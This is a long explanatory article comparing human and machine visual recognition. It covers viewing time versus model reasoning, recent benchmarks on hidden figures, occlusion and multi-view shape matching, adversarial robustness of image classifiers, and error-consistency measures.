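Ollikka and colleagues discuss several processes that could explain why people improve with more time to look. The simplest is that the brain accumulates evidence. Coarse and fine detail reach the visual cortex at different times, and each signal is noisy, so a longer look gives a more complete and reliable picture.

Feedback within the visual system, also called recurrent processing, may also explain why more time helps. Later stages of the visual cortex send signals back to earlier ones, which seems to help the brain group the parts of an object and fill in what is hidden. In the studies that Ollikka and colleagues cite, processing is mainly feedforward for roughly the first 80 milliseconds, and feedback starts after that. Evidence accumulation and feedback may also be the same process described at two levels, since feedback circuits are one way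 for the brain to accumulate evidence.

People can also move their eyes from one part of the object to another, and brain areas outside the visual cortex direct these movements. The movements take at least 150 milliseconds to begin, but 18.6 of the 29.1 points gained on rotated objects came between 40 and 150 milliseconds, so eye movements can't account for most of the improvement.

They could account for some of the rest, and so could mental rotation. In a 1985 experiment by Jolicoeur, people took longer to name a sketch of an everyday object the further it was turned from upright. But the unlimited condition also differed from the brief ones in that the two names were on the screen from the start and participants had already seen each image once. Ollikka and colleagues thought the earlier glimpse made a negligible difference because the task was so easy without a time limit.

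If feedback begins after about 80 milliseconds, the 200-millisecond exposure in the 2021 experiment allowed some of it, even with a mask. In that case, people probably scored higher than they would have with purely feedforward vision. A shorter exposure would have widened Noisy Student's lead, and a longer one might have narrowed it.

Machines don't necessarily need a process that helps people. Earlier researchers found that feedforward networks did badly at tasks such as judging whether two shapes are the same, and inferred that feedback was probably important. Firestone also cited this as an example of a difference between people and machines that superficial constraints don't explain. But when Funke and colleagues re-examined the tasks, they concluded that feedback might not be necessary.

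Gemini's result suggests the same about unusual poses. The researchers asked it to answer in one or two words, so it couldn't write out its reasoning, yet it still matched people with unlimited time. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that VLMs might benefit from reading the two names along with the image, as a person might look again at a "matchstick" after seeing that "stretcher" is an option. But SigLIP, which processes images and text separately, did about as well as GPT-4o. Broader training data may be the better explanation, at least for SigLIP.

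### People against the models of 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a repeat of the unusual-pose experiment with current models. The closest recent test, *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), includes GPT-5.4 but measures whether a model can judge the angle between two views of an object. A model could misjudge the angle and still recognize a chair in both views.

Other tasks do show how extra time for people affects the comparison. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), people counted animals' legs in pictures, some of which were altered to show the wrong number. Their accuracy rose from 72% after 0.2 seconds to 97% after two seconds. But they didn't need the extra time to beat the VLMs, since after only 0.2 seconds they counted correctly on half of the altered pictures, while the VLMs averaged 2%.

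The newest evidence is Kang, Wang and colleagues' *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares people with 20 VLMs on 960 two-choice questions about images from ten existing tests. The images are not specifically OOD, and the questions cover details and relations as well as object identity. People saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and a mask followed every image. They read the question either only after the image or both before and after it.

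| Human accuracy | Question only after the image | Question also before the image |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| No time limit | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Thirteen of the 20 models beat people who glimpsed the image and then read the question, but only six beat people who knew the question and had unlimited time. The models and questions were the same in both comparisons, so the other seven fell behind because people scored higher. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5%, well above people in every condition.

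Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points when people had unlimited time but only 1.8 points when they got a glimpse. Part of people's improvement in Ollikka and colleagues' experiment may likewise have come from seeing the two names while looking at the object.

The 81.0% score understates human ability, because Kang and colleagues displayed the images at most 6.7 inches wide and did not let people zoom in. On V*, a test that often asks about tiny details in large images, people with unlimited time and advance knowledge of the question scored 60.6%, although the human score originally reported for V* was 98.95%. The two figures come from different sets of questions and answer formats, but Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to make out on the screen. V* and two other tests with high-resolution or real-world images made up 30% of all questions, but 76% of those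 that a typical strong model answered correctly and the human majority did not. Letting people zoom in might therefore reduce Gemini's lead considerably.

Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced tests of this kind. They found that 52 included no human score and only one listed a time limit for its human participants.

### Matching viewing time with computation

Unlike the single-pass networks of 2021, many current models can generate intermediate text before they answer, and some generate more for harder problems. Comparing such a model with a person who has 200 milliseconds to look at the image limits the person but not the model.

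*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) measured this extra effort by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates before its answer. One task was to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. People take longer as the number of letters grows, and GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each added letter when the target was present. When the target was the only red letter, people found it about equally fast however many letters there were, and GPT-5.5's token count stayed flat too.

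With 32 letters, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 98% correct, about the same as people who could look until they answered. GPT-4o, which answered in a single pass, scored 50%, no better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% without extended reasoning and 98% with it. A single-pass score can therefore understate a model's ability, much as a brief exposure understates a person's.

Wick also blurred the letters until they were smears a few pixels across. Both frontier models still found the target. GPT-5.5 used more tokens at the blurriest level than at moderate ones, which is some evidence that a model may use more computation on a badly distorted image. But Opus 4.8 was just as accurate and typically used only about five tokens per trial, so token count is a poor guide to difficulty across models.

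More reasoning can help a model a great deal when a question combines several visual judgements, but it does not always help. Without reasoning, the four VLMs in *From Perception to Integration* (2026) answered about nine in ten simple visual questions correctly, but only 58.6% of questions that required them to combine the answers, where guessing gives 50%. Reasoning raised accuracy on the combined questions by 40.8 points when scored over matched pairs of images. On two other tests, stopping the reasoning early cut its length by about three-quarters and raised accuracy by around three points.

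There is no natural way to convert milliseconds into tokens, so no single setting puts people and models on equal terms. Measuring both at several settings is more informative. *SATBench* (Subramanian, Sizikova and Price, 2022) did this for object recognition with 148 people and four networks that can stop computing early. It compared how human accuracy rises with response time and how network accuracy rises with the number of arithmetic operations. Mayo and colleagues grade each image by the shortest flash people need to recognise it. A test graded this way could show whether a model fails mainly on images that people also need longer to recognise.

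Which human score to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. To study fast recognition, researchers can keep the brief exposure and compare people with models that answer in one pass. To find out who gives more correct answers, they should let people look for as long as they like and let models reason. For tests of VLMs, Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and giving them unlimited time, since the models also receive the question with the image. By that standard, the 2021 result shows that Noisy Student beat people who had a quick look, but not whether it would have beaten people who could study the same images.

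## Where do people still see what machines miss?

People are still much better than vision-language models at reading a word formed by the layout of a whole scene and at working out what the covered part of an object looks like. In tests from 2025 and 2026, people often led by more than 25 points on such tasks. But models closed a similar gap on matching 3D shapes in February 2026, and targeted training has greatly reduced the gap on reading hidden text.

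### Twelve kinds of puzzle picture

Gestalt psychology studies how people group separate parts into a whole, such as when they see a ring of dots as a circle. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) draws on this work to test vision with 2,813 pictures in 12 families. No single part of a picture reveals the target. In one, white ornaments on a park bench form the word "Faith". To make such pictures, the researchers gave an image generator a word as a stencil and had it create a scene around the letters.

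The test included 11 VLMs: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI; Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.5 Flash from Google; and Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5V-Turbo, Llama 4 Maverick, LLaVA-Next-110B and Mistral Large 3. An answer counted only if it named the complete target. The models averaged 18.68% across the 12 families, and the best, GLM-5V-Turbo, reached 29.69%. Seven people averaged 66.43%.

| Target | Best model in the family | People |
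|---|---|---|
| Chinese text with some strokes covered | 78.1% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 62.9% |
| Chinese idiom fused into one character, easier | 1.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.5 Flash) | 62.9% |
| Chinese idiom fused into one character, harder | 7.7% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 42.9% |
| Animal drawn with typed characters | 47.4% (GPT-4o) | 68.6% |
| Animal in sparse black and white patches | 88.2% (GLM-5V-Turbo) | 71.4% |
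| Figure in a field of coloured dots | 46.6% (GPT-5.1) | 65.7% |
| Phrase split between letters and their shadow | 78.5% (Qwen3.7-Plus) | 77.1% |
| Mirrored text | 78.5% (GLM-5V-Turbo) | 37.1% |
| Person in an abstract portrait | 7.9% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 57.1% |
| Word hidden in a scene | 8.4% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 82.9% |
| Phrase hidden in a scene | 17.5% (Llama 4 Maverick, LLaVA-Next) | 88.6% |
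| Animal hidden in a scene | 5.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 80.0% |

The best model beat people in four families, although its lead on shadows is too small to be meaningful. No model did well in every family. Even picking the best model for each family would give an average score below 39%.

People scored highest on the three families with something hidden in a scene, while no model reached 18% on any of them. Without these families, people would average 60.6% and GLM-5V-Turbo 38.5%, so the human lead would shrink from 37 points to 22.

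### How fair is the comparison?

The models saw every picture, but each person saw only 60 of a sample of 120. A family's human score therefore comes from 35 answers to ten pictures and has a standard error of about eight points. To rule out differences in the pictures or the questions as the cause of the gap, Pu and colleagues gave three models one of the 60-picture forms, with the same wording and scoring. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30.0%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.3% and GPT-5.5 18.3%. The two people who took that form averaged 66.7%. The gap is almost the same as in the full test, but two people are too few to show how much human scores vary.

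The researchers removed pictures whose targets people could not recognise, which favours people because there was no similar rule for the models. However, this screening can't explain the largest gaps. It removed none of the 114 hidden phrases, where people led by 71 points. It removed the largest share, about 60% of the candidates, from the animals in typed characters and in black and white patches, and models beat people on the patches. The choice of picture families probably matters more, since the researchers looked for targets that people can recognise.

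Some families also test knowledge, since nobody can name a stranger in a portrait or complete an idiom they have never learned. Some companies also train their models not to identify real people, which may help explain the low scores on portraits.

The scoring may have marked some of the models' correct answers wrong. They named only 74 to 81% of the animals in a comparison set of ordinary photographs, which is surprisingly low. They also had to answer within 1,024 tokens, perhaps too few for a model that reasons at length, and they had no tools for shrinking or blurring a picture. But the prompts described how each kind of picture worked. The prompt for hidden words included advice to view the image as if from a distance or while squinting.

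In a second experiment, seven people and three models saw grids of nine new pictures and had to select every picture that contained a given target, such as a hidden zebra. People got the whole grid right 66% of the time and the models 21%. The models solved only grids of black and white patches. Because the target was given, their failures on the other kinds did not come from having to name it.

Models newer than these were available by November 2026, but newer models had not always done better on this test. GPT-5.5 scored 15.6% overall, compared with 21.6% for GPT-4o, largely because GPT-5.5 recognised hardly any of the animals in typed characters.

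### Why models miss letters that people can read

Some people hide web addresses and slogans in pictures to get past automatic moderation. In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,076 such images from a working moderation system. They scored transcriptions by their similarity to the correct text, with 100 for a perfect match. Six people scored 98.6, while Claude Opus 5 scored 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3. The images came from cases that models had missed in practice, so the scores can't be used to estimate how often models fail on hidden text.

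Peng and colleagues then tested three possible causes in a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. Fine detail might mask the large letters, the image might take up too many tokens (the pieces into which a model divides its input), or the contrast might be too low. Blurring the images raised the score from 26.4 to 39.3 without reducing the number of tokens. With the input cut to 64 tokens, the score was 29.2 without extra blurring and 67.0 with strong blurring. Changing the contrast helped much less. Fine detail is therefore a major cause, and the number of tokens may also matter.

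The model's internal features did encode whether an image contained hidden text. A simple classifier using those features could detect hidden text almost perfectly, but it was much worse at identifying which character was present.

Training removed most of the problem. One copy of the model, the teacher, received the original image, a version shrunk to an eighth of its width and height, and the correct text. A second copy, the student, received only the original and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text. The student scored 88.6 but became slightly worse at reading ordinary documents. Training only the language part of the model gave a score of 29.3, while training only the vision part gave 71.1, so most of the weakness seems to lie in how the model encodes the image.

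Results differ on whether shrinking the image is enough without training. *SemVink* (2025) introduced the HC-Bench test, on which VLMs recognised at most 5.4% of hidden words and objects in full-size images but at least 91% when the images were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels wide. Peng and colleagues shrank images from the same test to 40 by 40 pixels, and none of the four large models they tried scored above 25%. The two studies used different models, which may explain part of the difference.

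### A human lead that closed

In the odd-one-out task, an observer sees three images. Two show the same object from different angles, and the observer has to pick the third, which shows a different object. Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, assembled more than 2,000 of these triplets and collected 35,000 human answers. The objects include chairs and cars without surface texture, as well as invented shapes that have no name. Some participants did a variant in which they matched an image to one of two others, so the researchers put all scores on a common scale:

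normalised accuracy = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Scores are adjusted so that 0% means guessing and 100% means no errors. People scored 78%, while the best model, the largest version of DINOv2, scored 44%. DINOv2 learned from single images without labels.

In February 2026, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa tested a different kind of network, VGGT, on this benchmark (*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*). VGGT scored 83.0% and people 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). DINOv2-Large scored 28.5%. In a choice among three images, these scores correspond to about 89% correct answers for VGGT, 86% for people and 52% for DINOv2-Large.

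VGGT starts with the features that DINOv2-Large extracts from each image, then passes them through 24 more layers that relate the images to one another. It learned from sets of photographs of the same scene taken from different places. For each set, it had to predict where the cameras were and how far away every point was. It also had to give a confidence c for each predicted distance. Leaving out a term for smoothness, the penalty at one pixel is

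c · |predicted distance − true distance| − α log c

where α is a constant. If the typical error is e, the penalty is lowest at c = α/e. The network therefore learns to be confident where its errors are small.

The researchers used this confidence to solve the odd-one-out task without further training. They gave VGGT the three images two at a time. When both images show the same object, the network can match points between them, and its confidence is usually high. They chose the image whose pairs had the lowest confidence as the odd one out.

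VGGT and DINOv2-Large have the same first stage, so the improvement must come from what follows it. But VGGT also looks at two images together, while DINOv2 processes them one at a time, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the training from that of joint processing. Three other multi-view models, DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3, did not reach human accuracy, so this general kind of training is not enough by itself.

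VGGT matched people who had plenty of time and typically took three to four seconds. When images appear for less than 100 milliseconds, people lose their lead over ordinary vision models on such tasks, according to the 2024 paper by Bonnen and colleagues. The same trials were also hard for both people and VGGT, with people getting 63% right where VGGT's confidence was lowest and 92.5% where it was highest.

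*Can These Views Be One Scene?* (2026) reports that learned 3D reconstruction models can find apparent geometric support even in images from different scenes or in pure noise, so a model's high confidence doesn't always mean that two views belong together. Even an overconfident VGGT can solve the odd-one-out task, as long as it assigns the highest confidence to the matching pair.

VLMs, which unlike VGGT can answer questions in words, are still poor at combining views. In *SSMNBench* (2026), people correctly answered 93.0% of questions that required several camera views, compared with 44.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without one of the necessary views, people's accuracy fell to 61.8% but Gemini's only to 41.9%, so Gemini had apparently made little use of that view. Newer models have a similar weakness. In *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs to count the objects in two photographs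 of a scene. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 81.5% of the time when both photographs showed the same objects, but only 50.0% when each showed some objects that the other did not.

### What is behind the obstacle?

On LAION-C, models were much better than people at recognising objects covered with stickers or shapes, but in 2025 people were well ahead at working out what the covered part of an object looks like. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 VLMs on 4,588 questions about 1,365 photographs, each with an extra object inserted. The original photographs showed exactly what the inserted object covered.

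| Task | Guessing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one named object partly hide another? | 50% | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| Is this object partly hidden? | 50% | 76.7% | 96.7% |
| Which description fits the complete object? | 25% | 66.3% | 91.3% |
| Reasoning about the complete object, such as counting a truck's tyres | 25% | 51.1% | 84.0% |
| What percentage of the object is hidden? | 25% | 32.5% | 79.0% |
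| Average | 35% | 62.2% | 89.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 22 models. The human baseline comes from three volunteers, who each answered a different set of 500 questions. That is enough to establish a 27-point gap, but not to measure how much people differ. The researchers discarded images in which the object was too hidden to recognise.

Many models failed to detect that anything was hidden. Average accuracy on the descriptions fell from 57% when less than a fifth of the object was hidden to 37% when at least two-fifths was. Letting three of the models reason before answering raised their averages by about five points, far too little to close the gap. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

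### Do the remaining leads have a common cause?

Pu and colleagues found only a weak tendency for models that did well on one family of GestaltBench to do well on the others. Across the 66 pairs of families, the average rank correlation between models' scores was 0.16, and in 23 pairs it was zero or negative. If all these failures came from a single missing ability, the scores should usually be more closely correlated. This is evidence against a common cause, but not strong evidence, because nearly all models scored close to zero in several families, where small differences could be chance.

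Masking by fine detail explains some of the failures. Hidden words, hidden animals and pictures made of typed characters all have fine detail that forms something other than the target. Models did much better on the black and white patches, which remove most of the texture. But masking doesn't explain why models have trouble following a line. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave people and models 388 basic visual puzzles. Adults scored 94.1% and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. On puzzles that involved tracing lines through a tangle, people scored 89.5% and Gemini 13.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that models struggle partly because they have to put a visual solution into words. Image generators that could draw the route showed some promise.

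A broader explanation is that models have lacked suitable training images, and the cases where they have caught up with people support it. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 people and 1,038 models on objects drawn as broken outlines. People still recognised half of the objects with only 35% of the fragments left, while most models were barely better than guessing. But the size of a model's training set correlated strongly with its accuracy (0.81), and GPT-4o came close to people. People also led on silhouettes in 2021, but *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) found that 34 of 45 models were more accurate than people on them.

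Humans' remaining leads could therefore be the ones researchers have found most recently. People who design these tests look for tasks that models fail, so their results can't show how common such tasks are. Hidden text is a partial exception, because researchers have known about it for some time and newer models do no better on it. On HC-Bench, the best VLM scored 5.4% in 2025, and Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same in October 2026. The small model that Peng and colleagues trained on other hidden text scored 44.6%.

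## Do deliberately altered images put people back in front?

People do much better than a network on images altered to mislead that network. On the most widely used test, the best network of 2024 recognised about 74% of such images, and researchers estimated that people would recognise about 90%. The comparison favours people because the alterations target only the network, although some of them mislead people too.

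### Average case and worst case

The earlier comparisons used images with random noise. Accuracy on such images measures average-case robustness, which is how often an observer is right across typical distortions. Worst-case robustness, also called adversarial robustness, is how often an observer is right after the most harmful change the rules allow.

Suppose a test allows 1,000 different small changes to a photograph of a frog, and a network recognises the frog after 999 of them. Its average-case accuracy on that photograph is 99.9%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero, because one change makes it fail. A network can therefore recognise images with random noise better than people do and still be easy to fool with deliberate changes.

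The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on images altered to mislead it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write its goal as

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image with label y, δ is a change to the image, S is the set of allowed changes, and θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network f. The inner maximum finds the allowed change that gives the largest penalty L. E averages these worst penalties over all images, and training adjusts θ to minimize this average. The formula would describe training for average-case robustness if an average over random changes replaced the inner maximum.

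### The best score on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as frog, horse and truck. Under the standard rule, an attacker can change each colour value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy on 10,000 test images under a fixed set of four attacks.

| Network | Unaltered images | Under attack |
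|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| An early adversarially trained network, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60% | 73.10% |

The ordinary network fails on every image. In the 2017 Tübingen experiment, VGG-16 still got 44% of images right when moderate random noise shifted pixels by up to 10% of their range. The two tests used different images and classes, but random changes clearly do far less harm than deliberately chosen ones.

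The record has not changed since 2024. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a way to suppress small variations in the features of an adversarially trained network. The method seemed to raise the best score to 75.28%, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives that number for the most robust model. But a stronger attack lowered the model's score to 73.10%, so the leaderboard ranked it second in April 2026. Any such score is an upper limit on robustness, because a fixed set of attacks may miss the most harmful change. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, therefore invites outside researchers to test the listed networks with attacks tailored to them.

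### Where the human 90% comes from

The best network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 images under attack. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' own team classified these 2,629 altered images at their own pace, and later the unaltered originals. The team assumed that people would also get the other 7,371 images right, since the network had. This gives

(7,371 + average number correct out of 2,629) / 10,000 = 90.46%

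The three people therefore recognised about 1,675 of the altered images, or 64%. GPT-4 recognised 44%, which the same formula turns into 85.31%.

The images were altered to mislead the network, not these three people or GPT-4. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the figures don't show how either would do against an attack designed for them. The 17-point human lead thus compares the network's worst case with people's performance on images meant to fool the network. GPT-4, which wasn't the target either, trailed the people by only five points, so much of their lead over the network probably comes from not being the target. The human figure is also an upper estimate, because people would surely misclassify a few of the 7,371 images they never saw.

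### Why people fail at all

Some of the altered images no longer match their labels. One picture of a horse, for example, looks like a dog after the attack. The test still counts "horse" as the only correct answer, on the assumption that a 3% change can't alter what a picture shows.

Bartoldson and colleagues checked how often this assumption fails. They called an image valid if at least two of the four observers (the three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, often because the picture now clearly showed the wrong object. The rest showed no clear object.

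The attack did not cause every human error. People's accuracy on the altered images was 25% lower than on the originals, which implies that they also misidentified more than a tenth of the originals. The network gets about 630 of the 10,000 test images wrong before any alteration, and these count among its 2,629 failures. Some photographs are hard to make out at 32 by 32 pixels.

| | All images | Without the 727 invalid images |
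|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Leaving out the invalid images raises both scores by about six points, so the gap stays at 17 points. The human score rises partly because most of the images left out are ones that people had failed to recognise.

People are therefore not a perfect reference on this test. A network that saw exactly as people do would score below 100%, and it might score below 90%, because an attacker could choose changes that exploit its weaknesses.

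### Would a larger network reach 90%?

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far adversarial training could go with more computing power. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss L from the number of adjustable values N and the number of training images D. For synthetic images of ideal quality, it is

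L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. The fit gave E = 0.48. A second fit, which related loss to accuracy, turns this into a limit on accuracy:

1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 ≈ 0.90

Even an unlimited network with unlimited data would thus level off near 90%. Reaching the human estimate would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement would have to come from better training methods and architectures.

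They see the match between this limit and the human 90% as a sign that invalid images cause both. Invalid images must lower both figures, but such a close match may be partly luck. An alternative version of their law has E = 0.52, which the same conversion turns into a limit of 87%. They also extrapolate the law far beyond the networks they trained, which all share one architecture, and the human figure comes from three people.

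### Alterations that mislead people

Earlier experiments had found that images altered to mislead networks can affect people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people images for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of masks. Participants had to choose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". The changes were four or five times CIFAR-10's limit, large enough to see but meant to be too small to change the answer of someone with unlimited time.

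A visible alteration might cause errors just by degrading the picture. As a control, some images carried the same alteration upside down, which should degrade the picture about as much without favoring the wrong answer. In another condition, both available answers were wrong. For example, a participant might have to choose "cat" or "dog" for an airplane altered to look more like a dog to a network. This tested whether the alteration could steer a choice as well as cause errors. Elsayed and colleagues found that the alterations did influence people's choices.

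The effect seemed to depend on the short exposure, but later work found stronger alterations that do not depend on it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, asked online participants to sort pictures into nine animal categories. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds with no mask. The researchers limited the total size of each change to the equivalent of shifting every colour value by just under 8% of its range. Random changes of this size hardly affect people.

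Changes designed to mislead an ordinary network hardly affected people either. But when the researchers used an adversarially trained network to find the changes, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. The researchers could also steer people towards a chosen animal, which participants named 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. The results were much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

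So people, too, can be robust on average but much less robust in the worst case. They were still harder to mislead than the networks. Gaziv and colleagues needed changes about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second adversarially trained network. This comparison is fairer than the one on CIFAR-10 because the changes didn't directly target either the people or the second network.

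No one knows how low human accuracy could go, because researchers can use a network's internal calculations to search for the image change that harms its accuracy most, but they can't do the same with a person's brain. It is also debatable whether these participants made mistakes, since "bird" may be the better answer if a picture of a dog now looks like a bird to almost everyone.

### Side effects of adversarial training

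In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether adversarial training also helps with ordinary distortions, using five versions of ResNet-50 that differed in the size of the image changes used in training. The table shows each version's OOD accuracy over the 17 datasets, on which people scored 0.72 or 0.73.

| Size of change in training | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.545 |
| 0.5 | 0.551 |
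| 1 | 0.547 |
| 3 | 0.530 |
| 5 | 0.501 |

Mild adversarial training made almost no difference, while the strongest version lost 4.4 points. The losses were larger on some distortions, especially rotation, probably because the training covers only small changes to an image, and turning a photograph by 90 degrees changes most of its pixels a great deal. The networks also came to rely more on shape and less on texture, as people do, which should help on cue-conflict images and may have offset some of the losses in the average.

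Accuracy on unaltered photographs usually suffers too. Bunzel compared 184 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss ranged from 3.5 points on the easiest of four tests to 17.5 on the hardest. On ImageNet, where every network had an exact match, it was 8.5 points. The networks also differed in their training data and methods, so adversarial training may not account for all of the loss. The loss can be small. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scores only 1.1 points below the ordinary one in the leaderboard, though it needed 300 million extra synthetic images.

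### Do robust networks categorise images as people do?

The alterations that Gaziv and colleagues found suggest that adversarially trained networks have learned something about what people see. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether the boundaries between categories in such networks also match those of people. Using four of the most robust ImageNet networks and an image generator, they made 1,008 pictures that two of the networks labeled differently. One might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, with ten people judging each picture.

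On pictures designed to make two networks disagree, each network matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks matched their answer no more often than chance.

The experiment's design makes the first result look worse than it is. Whenever two networks disagree and a person must pick one of their labels, exactly one network matches the person, so the average over the four networks has to be 50%. A single network could still have done better. Reznik and colleagues calculated that one with human-like categories would have agreed with people about 86% of the time, but none of the four came close.

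Their test of 17 other adversarially trained networks avoids this problem, because none of these was used to make the pictures. The networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher worst-case accuracy did not agree with people more often.

Adversarial training keeps a network's answers stable only within a small distance of ordinary photographs. It doesn't directly constrain its answers on pictures further away, such as these generated ones, which people still sorted consistently. All 21 networks were adversarially trained, so the study can't show whether ordinary networks would have agreed with people more or less often.

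## Do models that beat people make the same mistakes as people?

In 2021 the answer was mostly no. Noisy Student recognised more of the distorted images than people did, but its errors were only weakly related to theirs. Some newer models come closer. On silhouettes, four models tested in 2026 were at least as accurate as people, and their errors matched people's about as closely as people's errors match each other's.

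### Two measures of agreement

Suppose a person and a model classify the same images. Observed consistency is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong:

c_obs = (images both get right + images both get wrong) / all images

High accuracy is enough to make this number high. If two observers are each right on 95% of images and their errors are unrelated, they still agree on

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

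or 90.5% of the images. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore introduced error consistency, which counts only the agreement above this level. It is Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between raters, applied to right and wrong answers:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

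Kappa is 1 if two observers always succeed and fail on the same images, and 0 if their errors are unrelated. Suppose the two observers above each miss 50 of 1,000 images. By chance they would share two or three errors. If they share 25 instead, they agree on 950 images, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.47. Observed consistency is only 4.5 points higher than the 90.5% expected by chance, although they share about ten times as many errors.

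*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a more concrete way to interpret kappa. If one observer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images and answers independently on the rest, kappa equals the share copied, provided both are equally accurate. The average kappa between two people on the 2021 benchmark is about 0.39, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, so their results are as similar as if one person had copied the other's on about 39% of the images.

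### Noisy Student agreed with people mostly by being right

Geirhos and colleagues calculated both measures for all 52 models in their 2021 comparison. They calculated kappa separately for each condition and each participant before averaging. Pooling the conditions would have made people and models seem to share errors simply because both do worse on heavy noise than on light noise.

| | Observed consistency | Error consistency | Accuracy difference |
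|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 0.764 | 0.169 | 0.040 |
| CLIP | 0.758 | 0.281 | 0.023 |
| SWSL, best version | 0.752 | 0.237 | 0.028 |
| ViT-L, 14 million images | 0.744 | 0.206 | 0.035 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.665 | 0.208 | 0.087 |
| AlexNet | 0.597 | 0.165 | 0.118 |

Noisy Student had the highest observed consistency of all the models but ranked 45th in error consistency, about level with AlexNet. It agreed with people so often mainly because both were right on most images. CLIP recognised fewer images, but its errors were the most like people's of any model.

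The last column is a third measure of similarity, on which lower is better. For each condition, the team subtracted the model's accuracy from a participant's and squared the result:

accuracy difference = average of (human accuracy − model accuracy)²

This measure squares the difference between human and model accuracy, so it penalizes models for beating people as well as for falling short. If people score 70%, a model that scores 80% gets the same penalty (0.01) as one that scores 60%. A perfect model would get 0.09, slightly worse than ResNet-50's average. Noisy Student had the highest accuracy but came only eighth on this measure.

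The benchmark's main ranking averages a model's ranks on these three measures, which puts CLIP first and Noisy Student 18th. Averaging them makes sense for a scientist who wants a model of human vision, but the separate accuracy ranking is more useful for choosing an accurate classifier.

### More accurate models became more human-like on only five datasets

On the five datasets where people led in 2021, such as sketches and silhouettes, a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly, but on the other 12, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. On sketches, the errors of CLIP and SWSL were nearly as consistent with people's as two people's are with each other, and some models agreed more with people than with standard networks.

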